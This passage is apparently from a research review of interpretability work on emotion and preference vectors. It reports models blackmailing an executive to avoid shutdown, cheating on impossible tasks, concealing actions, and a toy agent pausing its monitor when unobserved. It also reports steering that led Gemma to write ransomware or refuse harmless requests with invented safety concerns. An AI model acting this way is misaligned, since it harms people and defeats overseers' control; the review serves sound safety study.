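Researchers have also used blackmail scenarios to test emotion vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to concepts such as "desperate" or "calm". In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic computed 171 such vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering with the "desperate" and "calm" vectors moved the model's blackmail rate between 0% and 72%. The team calls the patterns behind the vectors "functional emotions" because of what they do inside the model, and does not claim that the model feels anything.

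### Making and checking the vectors

Sonnet 4.5 wrote the material itself: short stories about a character who feels a given emotion, with 12 stories for each emotion and each of 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, sets out the rest of the recipe. For an emotion e,

v_e = average activation over stories about e − average activation over stories about the other emotions,

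where the average within each story starts at the 50th token. The team then removed the directions that account for half of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, since variation of that kind occurs without any emotion in the text.

Barenholtz tested how much of the decoding evidence can be reproduced without a language model. The original stories are not public, so the test used 709 stories that another model wrote about 12 emotions under the same prompt. The test represented each story as the average of its words' static vectors, which ignores word order and context. Directions built from these averages assigned new stories to the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. A story about a man facing arrest shares vocabulary with other stories of desperation even if it never names the emotion, so success at classifying stories is weak evidence that a model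 represents more than word associations.

Other checks are harder to explain this way. In one, a user who has taken Tylenol asks whether to take more, and the stated dose rises from 500 to 16,000 milligrams. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although the wording hardly changed. Results on ordinary text are less clear. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined the tokens on which emotion vectors in an open model were most active. It found that 51.5% of these peaks fell on tokens without conceptual content, such as numerals, compared with 66.0% for 200 random directions.

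### Steering toward desperation and calm

In the scenario, the model works as an email assistant at a company. It learns from the emails that it is about to be shut down, and that the chief technology officer responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* notes that the model tested was an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and that the released version rarely does this.

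| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, attributes the 72% blackmail rate to "desperate" alone. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, attribute it to raising "desperate" while suppressing "calm". On either account, the odds of blackmail rise about ninefold, from 0.28 to 2.57.

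Steering with "angry" had a less regular effect. A moderate amount raised the blackmail rate, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. Under some grading rules, this would count as an improvement. The rule in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for instance, requires a threat to the person concerned and excludes merely sharing the secret with others. The blackmail rate can therefore fall while the model's conduct remains just as harmful, so a study of resistance to shutdown should score everything the model does about the shutdown.

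The experiment shows that changing these representations can change whether the model chooses blackmail, in this scenario and this snapshot. In ordinary runs, "desperate" became more active while the model weighed its options and returned to its usual level when the model went back to routine emails. This correlation is consistent with the model's own desperation activity contributing to the 22% blackmail rate without steering, but adding a vector does not test that. A closer test would hold "desperate" at the level it has in a run without blackmail and see whether the rate falls.

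Ablation with a matched control is feasible. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models that were classifying the sentiment of tweets. Accuracy fell by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than it did after removing matched random subspaces. The models apparently rely on these directions a little to classify sentiment, but this result does not show whether the directions affect decisions under threat.

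### A smaller replication with controls

*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* repeats the experiment with Gemma 3 12B in a similar scenario. The vector comes from 20 pairs of sentences, and each pair describes the same situation once desperately and once calmly. The paper also measures how many outputs still make sense.

| Steering at layer 16 | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
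| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

The study used 15 to 20 runs per condition, and the figures for the emotion vector are all consistent with 15. If each condition had 15 runs, calm steering at strength 1 reduced the number with blackmail from 10 to 2, which is unlikely to be chance, but desperate steering increased it by only 2. So the evidence that the vector works in both directions is weak.

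Steering with random directions broke the model, so the blackmail rate under them is uninformative. The comparison does show that Gemma tolerates steering toward calm better than steering of the same size in a random direction. There was no random control at strength 1, where the calm result is cleanest. None of the controls was a vector with a meaning of its own, such as the bookshelf vector that changed GLM-5's blackmail rate.

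The study also trained a probe to predict whether Gemma was about to blackmail, which reached an AUROC of 0.74 by the end of the model's reasoning. Steering against this decision direction reduced blackmail only from 67% to between 53% and 60%, and ablating it at every layer produced gibberish. Yet the decision direction and the emotion direction have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The study applied them at different layers and scales, so the difference in their effects does not show that the emotional component is responsible. The study reports about 80% confidence in the steering effect and only 50% in the emotional interpretation.

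### A passing state or a standing disposition

Steering the model toward "desperate" may put it in a temporary state that makes drastic acts more likely, whatever is at stake, so the blackmail result may not show a lasting tendency to blackmail. Similarly, if a person who has never stolen anything takes bread during a famine, hunger made the theft more likely, but it would be a mistake to infer that the person is generally prone to stealing.

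The emotion vectors are local, meaning they track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. The same vector responds whether that emotion belongs to a fictional character, a user or the assistant. While Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's own situation when the story ends. A high reading on "desperate" therefore doesn't establish whose desperation it reflects. Steering is ambiguous in the same way, because it could change how the model treats the executive's predicament as well as its own.

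The system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview includes a small test of whether shifts in measured emotion persist. Anthropic asked the model questions about its own circumstances, some reworded to sound positive. Positive wording raised a combined measure of pleasant emotion while the model read the question. The difference was gone by the token just before the answer and absent from the first part of the answer, although a slight difference appeared in the answer's next paragraph.

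The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross conclude that the vectors are semantic representations of emotion concepts. They would want evidence of a sustained reorganisation of processing, for example in what the system attends to, before speaking of functional emotions. They argue that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas Claude's are consistent. But averaging over 1,200 stories yields a single vector however much the stories differ, so the consistency may come from the method. They also say that the model shows no narrowing of attention because its computation has a fixed structure. But a fixed network can still distribute its attention differently across inputs, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a learned direction changed how attention was distributed. Researchers could measure whether the "desperate" vector shifts attention toward the threat, and for how long.

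Steerability alone is weak evidence about the assistant's character. Jeong steered nine small models with emotion vectors, and a separate classifier detected the intended emotional shift in 37 of 40 pairs of texts. One of the models was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and no training as an assistant.

The difference between a state and a disposition can be written as a simple model. Let s be the activity of "desperate" when the model decides, and let z be 1 if the assistant faces shutdown and 0 if it does not. Then

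log-odds of a drastic act = a + b·s + c·z

Steering changes s, and the results suggest that b is positive. A tendency to resist shutdown as such would appear in c. The assistant faced shutdown in every run of the scenario, so z never varied, and steering in that scenario cannot reveal c.

Varying the threat and the pressure separately would. The rates below are invented to show what each hypothesis predicts.

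| Scenario | If only the passing state matters | If only a disposition to resist shutdown matters |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown ahead, with time and ways to appeal | 5% | 40% |
| Shutdown ahead, with no way out | 40% | 40% |
| A client's deadline about to pass, with no way out | 40% | 5% |
| Routine work | 5% | 5% |

The scenarios should also include a simulated tool for delaying shutdown, because steering toward calm could eliminate blackmail without reducing the model's use of the tool. A model's preferences can also depend on the persona it plays, so a disposition of the assistant would have to appear under more than one persona.

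A disposition could also act through the state. Suppose news of its own shutdown reliably raised the activity of the model's "desperate" vector more than news of an equally serious loss to someone else, and this increase led to resistance. The model would then have a standing tendency to enter a dangerous temporary state. In the equation, z would act through s, and c could be zero. Anthropic's questions to Mythos Preview bear on the first condition, whether shutdown news has this greater effect. Shutdown and deprecation formed one of nine topics, and none was notably more negative than the rest. But the questions were about the model's attitudes, with nothing at stake and no decision to make.

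The size of b may vary too. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used context to induce anger in models before a gambling game. Anger made the models less sensitive to the penalties for bad choices, but only in some combinations of model and agent design.

### Emotions or situations

In the equation, s is assumed to measure something like an emotion. Peiris (2026) questions this in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* and sets out two hypotheses. The first is that the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. The second is that the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and continues in a way that fits them. People describe situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories would capture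 some of these features. Steering with the "desperate" vector would then work because the vector resembles a representation of "an agent running out of options".

Peiris draws on three sets of findings about Mythos Preview:

- Emotion vectors of positive valence increased destructive actions during tasks, while negative ones reduced them. So did vectors for traits such as perfectionism, which are not emotions.
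- When the model could not solve a task, "desperate" rose, then fell once the model found a way forward, even if that way was a cheat. In one case "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.
- In two episodes of strategic concealment, Anthropic reported sparse autoencoder features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but no emotion readings.

Peiris argues that a response to the current situation explains all three, whereas the emotional account needs a different story for each. This argument isn't decisive, because different emotions lead people to different acts, and a model that treats a wrong proof as finished could represent satisfaction on either hypothesis. Peiris also describes earlier steering results for Sonnet 4.5 inconsistently, first writing that steering with "desperate" increased cheating on impossible programming tasks without making the text sound desperate,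 and later that such steering changed the tone but not the outcome. The first version agrees with The Decoder's account of the experiment's main result and counts against the idea that the vector affects only tone.

Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the concealment episodes. If the probes stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the safety-relevant information in those episodes lies outside the emotion vectors, and a monitor for desperation would miss it. Peiris also suggests checking whether cheating features become active before "desperate" does in the failed tasks, and how closely the concealment features align with the emotion vectors. A feature for unsafe code had a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the nearest emotion vectors.

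Flat readings would settle the question about monitoring but not the one about blackmail, because concealment may not involve desperation even if blackmail does. Active readings would not distinguish between the hypotheses either, because the second also predicts emotional readings in any situation that resembles those in emotional stories.

Researchers could better separate the two causes by writing versions of the blackmail scenario in which the assistant has many options or none, and describing each in both desperate and calm language. If the blackmail rate depended on the number of options but not on the language, that would favour the situational account. The sentence pairs used for Gemma's vector partly do this because they kept the situation fixed and changed only the emotion, though a desperate description may itself imply that few options remain. An interchange intervention could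 then copy the "desperate" component from a run with no options into one with many. If blackmail rose while the model still correctly listed its options when asked, the vector's effect would not come only from making the model misjudge its situation.

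## A vector that tracks and changes what a model chooses

Peiris's alternative to functional emotions was that the emotion vectors describe situations. Similarly, a direction that predicts a model's preferences might describe the options rather than how much the model values them. A model that prefers mathematics has to represent which tasks are mathematical, so a probe might predict its choices from the topic alone. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct published attempt to distinguish these possibilities. It calls a representation evaluative if the representation encodes how much the model values something and the model uses it to make choices. A descriptive representation encodes other features. For example, representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive.

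They expect an evaluative representation to have three properties. Changing it should change the model's choices. Its score for a given item should change when the model's preferences change. And it should mean the same thing for items that have little else in common.

### From choices to a direction

The study used Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, and 6,000 tasks that included everyday user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The team did the following:

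1. Show the model two tasks and let it choose which one to complete.
2. Repeat this for many pairs, then give each task a number μ, its utility, so that the numbers fit the choices as well as possible.
3. Run the model on each task alone and record an activation at the end of the prompt.
4. Train a linear probe on 5,000 tasks to predict μ from the activation, and test it on the other 1,000, using utilities from a separate round of choices.

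In its simplest form, the model that links utilities to choices is

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. Because the probe reads one task at a time, it cannot compare options. It can succeed only if the activation for a single task already carries information about how often the model would choose that task.

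The probe's predictions correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.87 on held-out tasks and at 0.83 on tasks from topics absent from training. For Qwen, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe had only learned to recognise kinds of task. They trained a second probe on the same utilities, but gave it the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. The encoder plays no part in Gemma's choices, so this probe's score estimates how well content alone can predict them. The probes on both models' own activations did better than this baseline, by a wider margin on unseen topics.

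Gemma's activations therefore contain information about its choices that a linear probe cannot get from a good summary of the text. That information could still be something other than a valuation, such as how difficult the task is for Gemma or whether it is about to refuse.

### Scores that change with the persona

If the probe measures valuations, its scores should change when the model's preferences change and the tasks stay the same. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied an answer that fulfilled each request. They then recorded the probe's score at the end of the answer, with and without a prompt that told the model to play a man who enjoys cruelty. The table shows, for Gemma, the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

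| Probe reads | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations (layer 32) | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With the evil persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful requests higher, while the encoder's probe still scored them lower. Gilg and colleagues conclude that descriptive features alone cannot produce the reversal. But the encoder also processed the persona prompt, and its gap shrank by 69%, so the text alone explains much of the shift. The encoder's scores for true and false statements did reverse when the prompt told the model to lie. A reversal is therefore not a sure sign of an evaluative representation, and the evidence for one is the difference between the two probes.

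That difference is also less general than it appears in the table. When the team read the probe at the end of the user's request, the evil persona narrowed the gap in both models but did not reverse it. The same happened in Qwen at the end of the answer. The gap for harm clearly reversed only in Gemma, after the model had processed a complete harmful answer, so the probe may partly measure how well an answer suits the character who gives it.

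Other tests changed the model's preference about a single subject. With prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often the model chose tasks on the named subject. Another test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether the last sentence expressed a liking or a dislike for some subject. Of 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

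A descriptive feature such as "this task matches an interest stated in the prompt" could pass both tests. It would be less likely to pass a test with conflicting preferences, such as giving a mathematics problem about cheese to a model that loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious. The prompt does not specify which preference should prevail, yet the probe's changes still correlated with the model's at 0.88.

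### Steering one option against the other

To test whether the probe's direction controls the model's choices, the team added it to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's while the model read both tasks. The steering strength c is a fraction of the average activation norm at the steered layer. As c rose from −0.06 to +0.06 at layer 23, Gemma went from choosing the steered task about 1% of the time to about 99%. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

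This design avoids a problem with the corrigibility and evaluation-awareness vectors, which researchers added across the whole answer. Making Gemma more agreeable, or damaging it, would not obviously shift its choice towards whichever task received the positive sign. Steering only one task gave about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's score worked well but raising it did little, perhaps because Gemma already rates most harmless tasks highly.

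The exact endpoints are exploratory. The team chose layer 23 using 50 pairs and strengths up to 0.05, tested it on 150 pairs, and extended the range to 0.06 after seeing the results. In 38 of the 150 pairs, at least one task had also appeared in the first set. These choices may have exaggerated the effect slightly but are very unlikely to have created one this large. The use of random directions as a control is a bigger weakness, since even a vector about an unrelated topic, bookshelves, changed GLM-5's blackmail rate. A vector contrasting long tasks with short ones, applied to the same tokens, would be a stricter control.

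A direction can respond to preferred options without controlling choice. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks the model's confidence that its current approach will succeed. They then trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word. In 36% of trials after training, up from 21% before, the preferred word had the highest value along the direction of all the words offered. But steering along the direction at an option's tokens in the prompt did not make the model choose that option more often. This contrasts with Gemma's preference vector, though the difference may be due to the models, since Gilg and colleagues could not steer a Qwen model either.

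### Why the best layers for reading and steering differ

The probe predicted utilities best around layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23 and had little effect beyond layer 35. The layers differ partly because the probe reads the token that closes the user's turn, while steering changes the tokens of the tasks.

An interchange intervention shows at which layers the choice reaches the closing token. Gilg and colleagues ran Gemma on the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the closing token's whole activation into the original run. Up to layer 24, this almost never changed Gemma's choice. From layer 28 to 34, it changed the choice more than half the time, and at layer 35 the effect almost disappeared. Gemma therefore seems to move its choice to the closing token at around layers 25 to 27 and to have finished using it there by layer 35. Changing the task tokens at layer 32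 is probably too late to affect the choice.

The copied activation contained both the position and the identity of the chosen task. When the team patched all layers at once, the choice changed in about 84% of runs with the same tasks, but in only 31% when two unrelated tasks replaced them. Because these patches copied the whole activation, they show where the model represents the choice, but not whether the preference vector carries it there.

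A similar gap between layers appears in models that process text, sound and images. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering one such model toward joy was 26 times as effective in its middle layers as at layer 27, where the probe worked best. However, that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. At layer 18 alone, the effect was about seven times as large as at layer 27, and its confidence interval just included zero. The paper also places the best steering layers between 48% and 74% of a model's depth. Layer 23 is at 37% of Gemma's depth, so that range is a poor guide for steering the tokens of an option.

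The best direction can differ as well as the best layer. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by Δ = (2, 2), and the first number has a variance of 1 within each class while the second has a variance of 4. A good probe gives less weight to the noisier number. Dividing each difference by its variance gives w = (2, 0.5), but an activation that moves from one class to the other changes equally in both numbers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two,

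w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where Σ contains the variances and covariances within the classes, and a larger λ brings the direction closer to Δ. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction lay closer to Δ than the best probe did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

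### Failed steering in Qwen and removal in Gemma

In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities even better than in Gemma, but steering with it hardly changed choices. The largest swing at any of six layers was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much greater steering strengths raised it to at most 0.17. Gilg and colleagues note that steering with a single direction is known to work less well in models like this one, which send each token through only some of their components.

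The choice of layers may also have contributed to the Qwen result. In Gemma, steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, or about 27% to 42% of the model's depth. The Qwen pilot tested layers at 25%, 50% and greater depths, but none between 25% and 50%, and used only ten pairs. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that Qwen lacks such a vector, but the evidence that the vector controls choice still comes only from Gemma.

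Even in Gemma, ablating the direction at every token left 98–99% of choices the same, including at layer 23. Ablating a random direction changed more, leaving 75–96% the same. The team favors the explanation that Gemma spreads the computation over many directions, so it can still choose after losing one. They also consider that removing any single direction may be too small a change to matter, but the results for random directions count against that.

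As in amnesic probing, the removal may also have been incomplete. In the two-number example, ablating the probe's direction (2, 0.5) still leaves about half the distance between the class averages. Ablating the average difference between high- and low-utility tasks would help test whether the removal was incomplete here too. The preference vector is unusually effective for controlling Gemma's choices, but the experiments do not show that Gemma needs it to choose.

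### Refusals and the active persona

The vector also changes which requests Gemma refuses. Adding it at all tokens with a strength of 0.05 raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma fulfilled from 0% to 65%, and the answers included working ransomware. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless requests and invent safety concerns.

A corrigibility vector increased help with harmful requests as an off-target effect. With this vector, the increase could be the intended effect, because a model that declines harmful tasks out of dislike should accept them once they score highly enough. Its effect also differs from switching off refusal, since strong positive steering sometimes made Gemma turn down tasks as beneath it. Whatever the explanation, using the vector to change a model's preferences risks weakening its safeguards.

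What the vector promotes depends on the persona Gemma is playing. With the evil persona, adding the vector raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9. With the default assistant, the rating stayed at about 1, the lowest score. The probe, trained only on the assistant's choices, also predicted the preferences of six other personas better than the assistant's own utilities did. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities but +0.24 with the probe's predictions. This is evidence that the personas share some internal mechanisms, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

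Probes transferred less well when the persona came from training. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, and probes barely transferred between the original and sadistic versions, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, a probe from the original model predicted the preferences of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the original model's utilities did.

A high score along the vector therefore indicates what the active persona prefers. It is weak evidence that the model has a stable disposition, since a different prompt can reverse the preference while the vector still tracks and changes what the model chooses. The same would be true of a vector that tracked a preference for human oversight.

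### Does the vector increase compliance with the prompt?

The vector might have made the evil persona more evil simply by making Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely. The best evidence against this is how steering changed the persona's choices. If the vector increased compliance with the prompt, the evil persona should still choose the harmful task when the vector is added to the harmless one. Instead, it chose whichever task the vector was added to. Steering also worked when the persona prompt appeared in an earlier message, with the share of choices for the steered task ranging from 0.10 to 0.90. Gilg and colleagues also trained the probe without any persona prompt, though they admit that a feature for compliance could still correlate with the assistant's preferences.

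These replies address the persona prompt, but each task is also an instruction. The vector could mark a task as the instruction to carry out, or just make it more prominent, and Gilg and colleagues accept that they have not excluded every explanation of this kind. Asking Gemma which task it would rather avoid would help distinguish preference from prominence. A preference vector should make it name the other task, while a prominence vector should make it name the steered one.

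### A general axis of good and bad

The vector might also encode a broad judgement that something is good, correct or acceptable. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found such an axis in eight models. They recorded activations while Qwen2.5-14B supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the direction along which the activations varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdicts and at 0.995 with positions along a separate axis for whether claims about the order of letters were true.

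Steering along this axis changed judgements about the tone of news headlines and choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not choices between "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's reasoning. To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h".

Like this axis, the preference vector separates true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, although Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on choices between tasks. They take the separation as evidence that the vector has a consistent evaluative meaning across contexts. One would also expect it if the vector were a general judgement axis.

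They respond to a related objection, that the probe only measures how good a task is in general. They applied a probe trained on one persona to another persona's activations. After they controlled for the second persona's utilities, the probe's predictions still correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's utilities. They argue that a general measure of task quality would have shown almost no correlation after this control.

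The result counts against a single scale of quality, but it also weakens the evaluative reading. Without the control, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the training persona and at 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations the probe was applied to. If a probe tracked only current valuations, its predictions should correlate more strongly with the preferences of the second persona. These probes have probably also learned which kinds of task their training persona likes, which is descriptive information. The figures come from the six prompted personas, so the assistant's own probe may contain more or less of this information.

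The reply also doesn't rule out that the probe tracks what the persona judges to be good, rather than what it prefers. A cruel character may judge cruelty good as well as prefer it, and then the two readings predict the same scores. They predict different scores when a persona judges one option better but chooses another. The study's slacker persona could be used to test this, because it is prompted to prefer a quick mediocre answer to a slow brilliant one. Researchers could ask it which of two tasks is more worthwhile and which it would rather do, and see which answer the probe's scores match.

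In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) raises a similar problem for three other studies, including the one on emotion vectors. The studies look for states that function like pleasure or displeasure, but Williams argues that their tests do not adequately distinguish such states from preferences, value judgements and role-play. Gilg and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring choices and making no claim about experience.

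### Choices and motivation

A model that chooses consistently between outcomes may not be motivated by those preferences in other situations. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The utilities predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, where a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

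Instructions to make an effort produced the preferred version in 77% of comparisons, so the models could have done better work. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse. The models therefore responded to some consequences, but their own rankings of outcomes did not affect how well they wrote.

The choices that Gilg and colleagues studied are closer to action, since Gemma completed the task it chose, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's models ranked distant outcomes that they had no real power to bring about. But a preference should influence more than which task a model chooses. Researchers could also test whether the probe's score for a task predicts how carefully Gemma does it, and whether steering the score changes the quality of the work when Gemma has no alternative to choose.

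## Representing human oversight and valuing it

A model represents human oversight if one of its internal states carries information about who may correct or stop it. It values oversight if that state also makes the model more likely to choose actions that preserve oversight, even when those actions make it do worse at its task or lose someone's approval. A burglar and a security guard may know equally well which cameras work but use that knowledge differently.

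A simple formula makes the difference precise. Suppose a model gives each possible action a the score

score(a) = T(a) + A(a) + w × O(a)

and takes the action with the highest score. T is the expected progress on the task, A the expected approval, and O the probability that authorised people can still correct or stop the model afterwards. A model that estimates O well represents oversight, and it values oversight if w is positive.

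In this example, an agent is moving a database while a monitoring tool slows it down. If the agent pauses the monitor, T is 5 and O is 0.2. If the agent leaves it on, T is 3 and O is 1, and the agent also earns 4 points of approval if its overseers would notice. The table gives the score for leaving the monitor on, then the score for pausing it.

| Weight on oversight | Overseers would notice | Nobody would notice |
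|---|---|---|
| w = 4 | 11 / 5.8: leaves it on | 7 / 5.8: leaves it on |
| w = 0 | 7 / 5: leaves it on | 3 / 5: pauses it |
| w = −2 | 5 / 4.6: leaves it on | 1 / 4.6: pauses it |

A probe for O would work equally well on all three models, and all three leave the monitor on when someone would notice. The model with w = −2 uses its accurate estimate of O to escape oversight. To distinguish it from the indifferent model, a researcher would need a case where pausing the monitor brings no other benefit.

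Steering along a direction that represents whether oversight is intact could also make a model act against oversight because the model values it. Suppose a vector makes the model with w = 4 believe that its overseers would stay in control if it paused the monitor, so that O for pausing rises from 0.2 to 1. The score for pausing then rises from 5.8 to 9. When nobody would notice, leaving the monitor on scores only 7, so the model now pauses it. The same vector would have no effect on the model with w = 0.

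Real models may not compute anything like this sum. The preference vector in Gemma is the closest thing to a score that researchers have found, but Gilg and colleagues built it from choices between tasks rather than choices about oversight.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Researchers have separated recognition from action more thoroughly for harmful requests than for oversight. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. The tests used chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

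Chat models receive a few fixed marker tokens after the user's instruction, and the team noticed that models refused much less often without them. This suggested that the decision to refuse arises at those markers, so the team compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates these two groups could reflect either harm or refusal. The informative cases are the model's mistakes. The team checked which of the two normal groups the mistakes resembled:

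| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model refused. They used the difference in mean activations at each position to compute a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

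This grouping is still correlational, and simple steering does not separate the directions, because adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests. The team therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their two worked examples show the pattern:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
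|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

The results for the harmfulness direction are convincing. Adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and answer "Certainly" when asked whether such a request could cause harm. A vector that only promoted words of refusal, or only words of agreement, would not produce both effects.

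The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. The team takes the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model's judgement did not change, but a vector that promotes negative words would also produce "No". The bomb example supports the second explanation, because the vector replaced "Certainly" with "No" there. In comments on the team's forum post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may work by directly eliciting refusal words. Neutral labels, such as "blue" for harmful and "green" for harmless, would better show whether the model's judgement had changed.

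In two other cases, models still represented requests as harmful but were less likely to refuse them. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, and fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. In the formula, the model's estimate remained while the weight on it fell. The harmfulness signal was also useful for monitoring. On requests that had jailbroken Qwen2 through persuasion, a classifier based on this signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

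*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but how separate they were depended on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions overlapped most around layer 12 and were nearly perpendicular in late layers. Researchers studying oversight who examined only one middle layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not distinguish recognising an overseer from deciding to comply.

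The model uses the harmfulness signal, unlike the phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer, which go unused. Changing the signal changes both what the model says about a request and whether it refuses. If changing an oversight direction had equivalent effects, that would be good evidence that the model's judgement about oversight affects its choices. The jailbreaks show that such an effect can still fail in conditions the experiment did not include.

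### Partisan structure that ordinary answers do not show

Training can also change what a model does with a representation while leaving the representation in place. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. It used a probe trained on the final model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the probe distinguished Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.935.

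Tam then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people", while the assistant described the proposal neutrally. Scores along the probe's direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the assistant. Tam notes that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship in the same way, because the probe came from the assistant.

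Using a sparse autoencoder, Tam identified five features for political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. None of them was active in the assistant on any of the 84 prompts, but they were rarely active in the base model either, so the contrast is modest. In the base model, the anti-Biden feature was active on one prompt and a feature for social-justice advocacy on six.

The intervention provides stronger evidence. Tam added two of the political features, three features for writing style and the full probe direction at layer 18. Each was tested on 12 prompts at five strengths, giving 360 texts per model. With the anti-Biden feature added at the highest strength, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant still described what the programmes were designed to do. Tam concludes that RLHF removed the causal effect of partisan structure on the text.

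"Severed" is too strong, because steering along the full partisan direction reversed the same assistant's stances in Tam's earlier work. At equal strength, the anti-Biden feature shifts the partisan score by 1.46 and the full direction shifts it by 12, so the assistant's stances may change only when the shift is large enough. The study also does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of learning to follow instructions.

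Tam also argues that the assistant still represents the steered content, because steering shifted the partisan score equally in both models. But this would happen in any model. If ω is the probe's weight vector, adding αd to an activation h gives

(h + αd)·ω = h·ω + α(d·ω)

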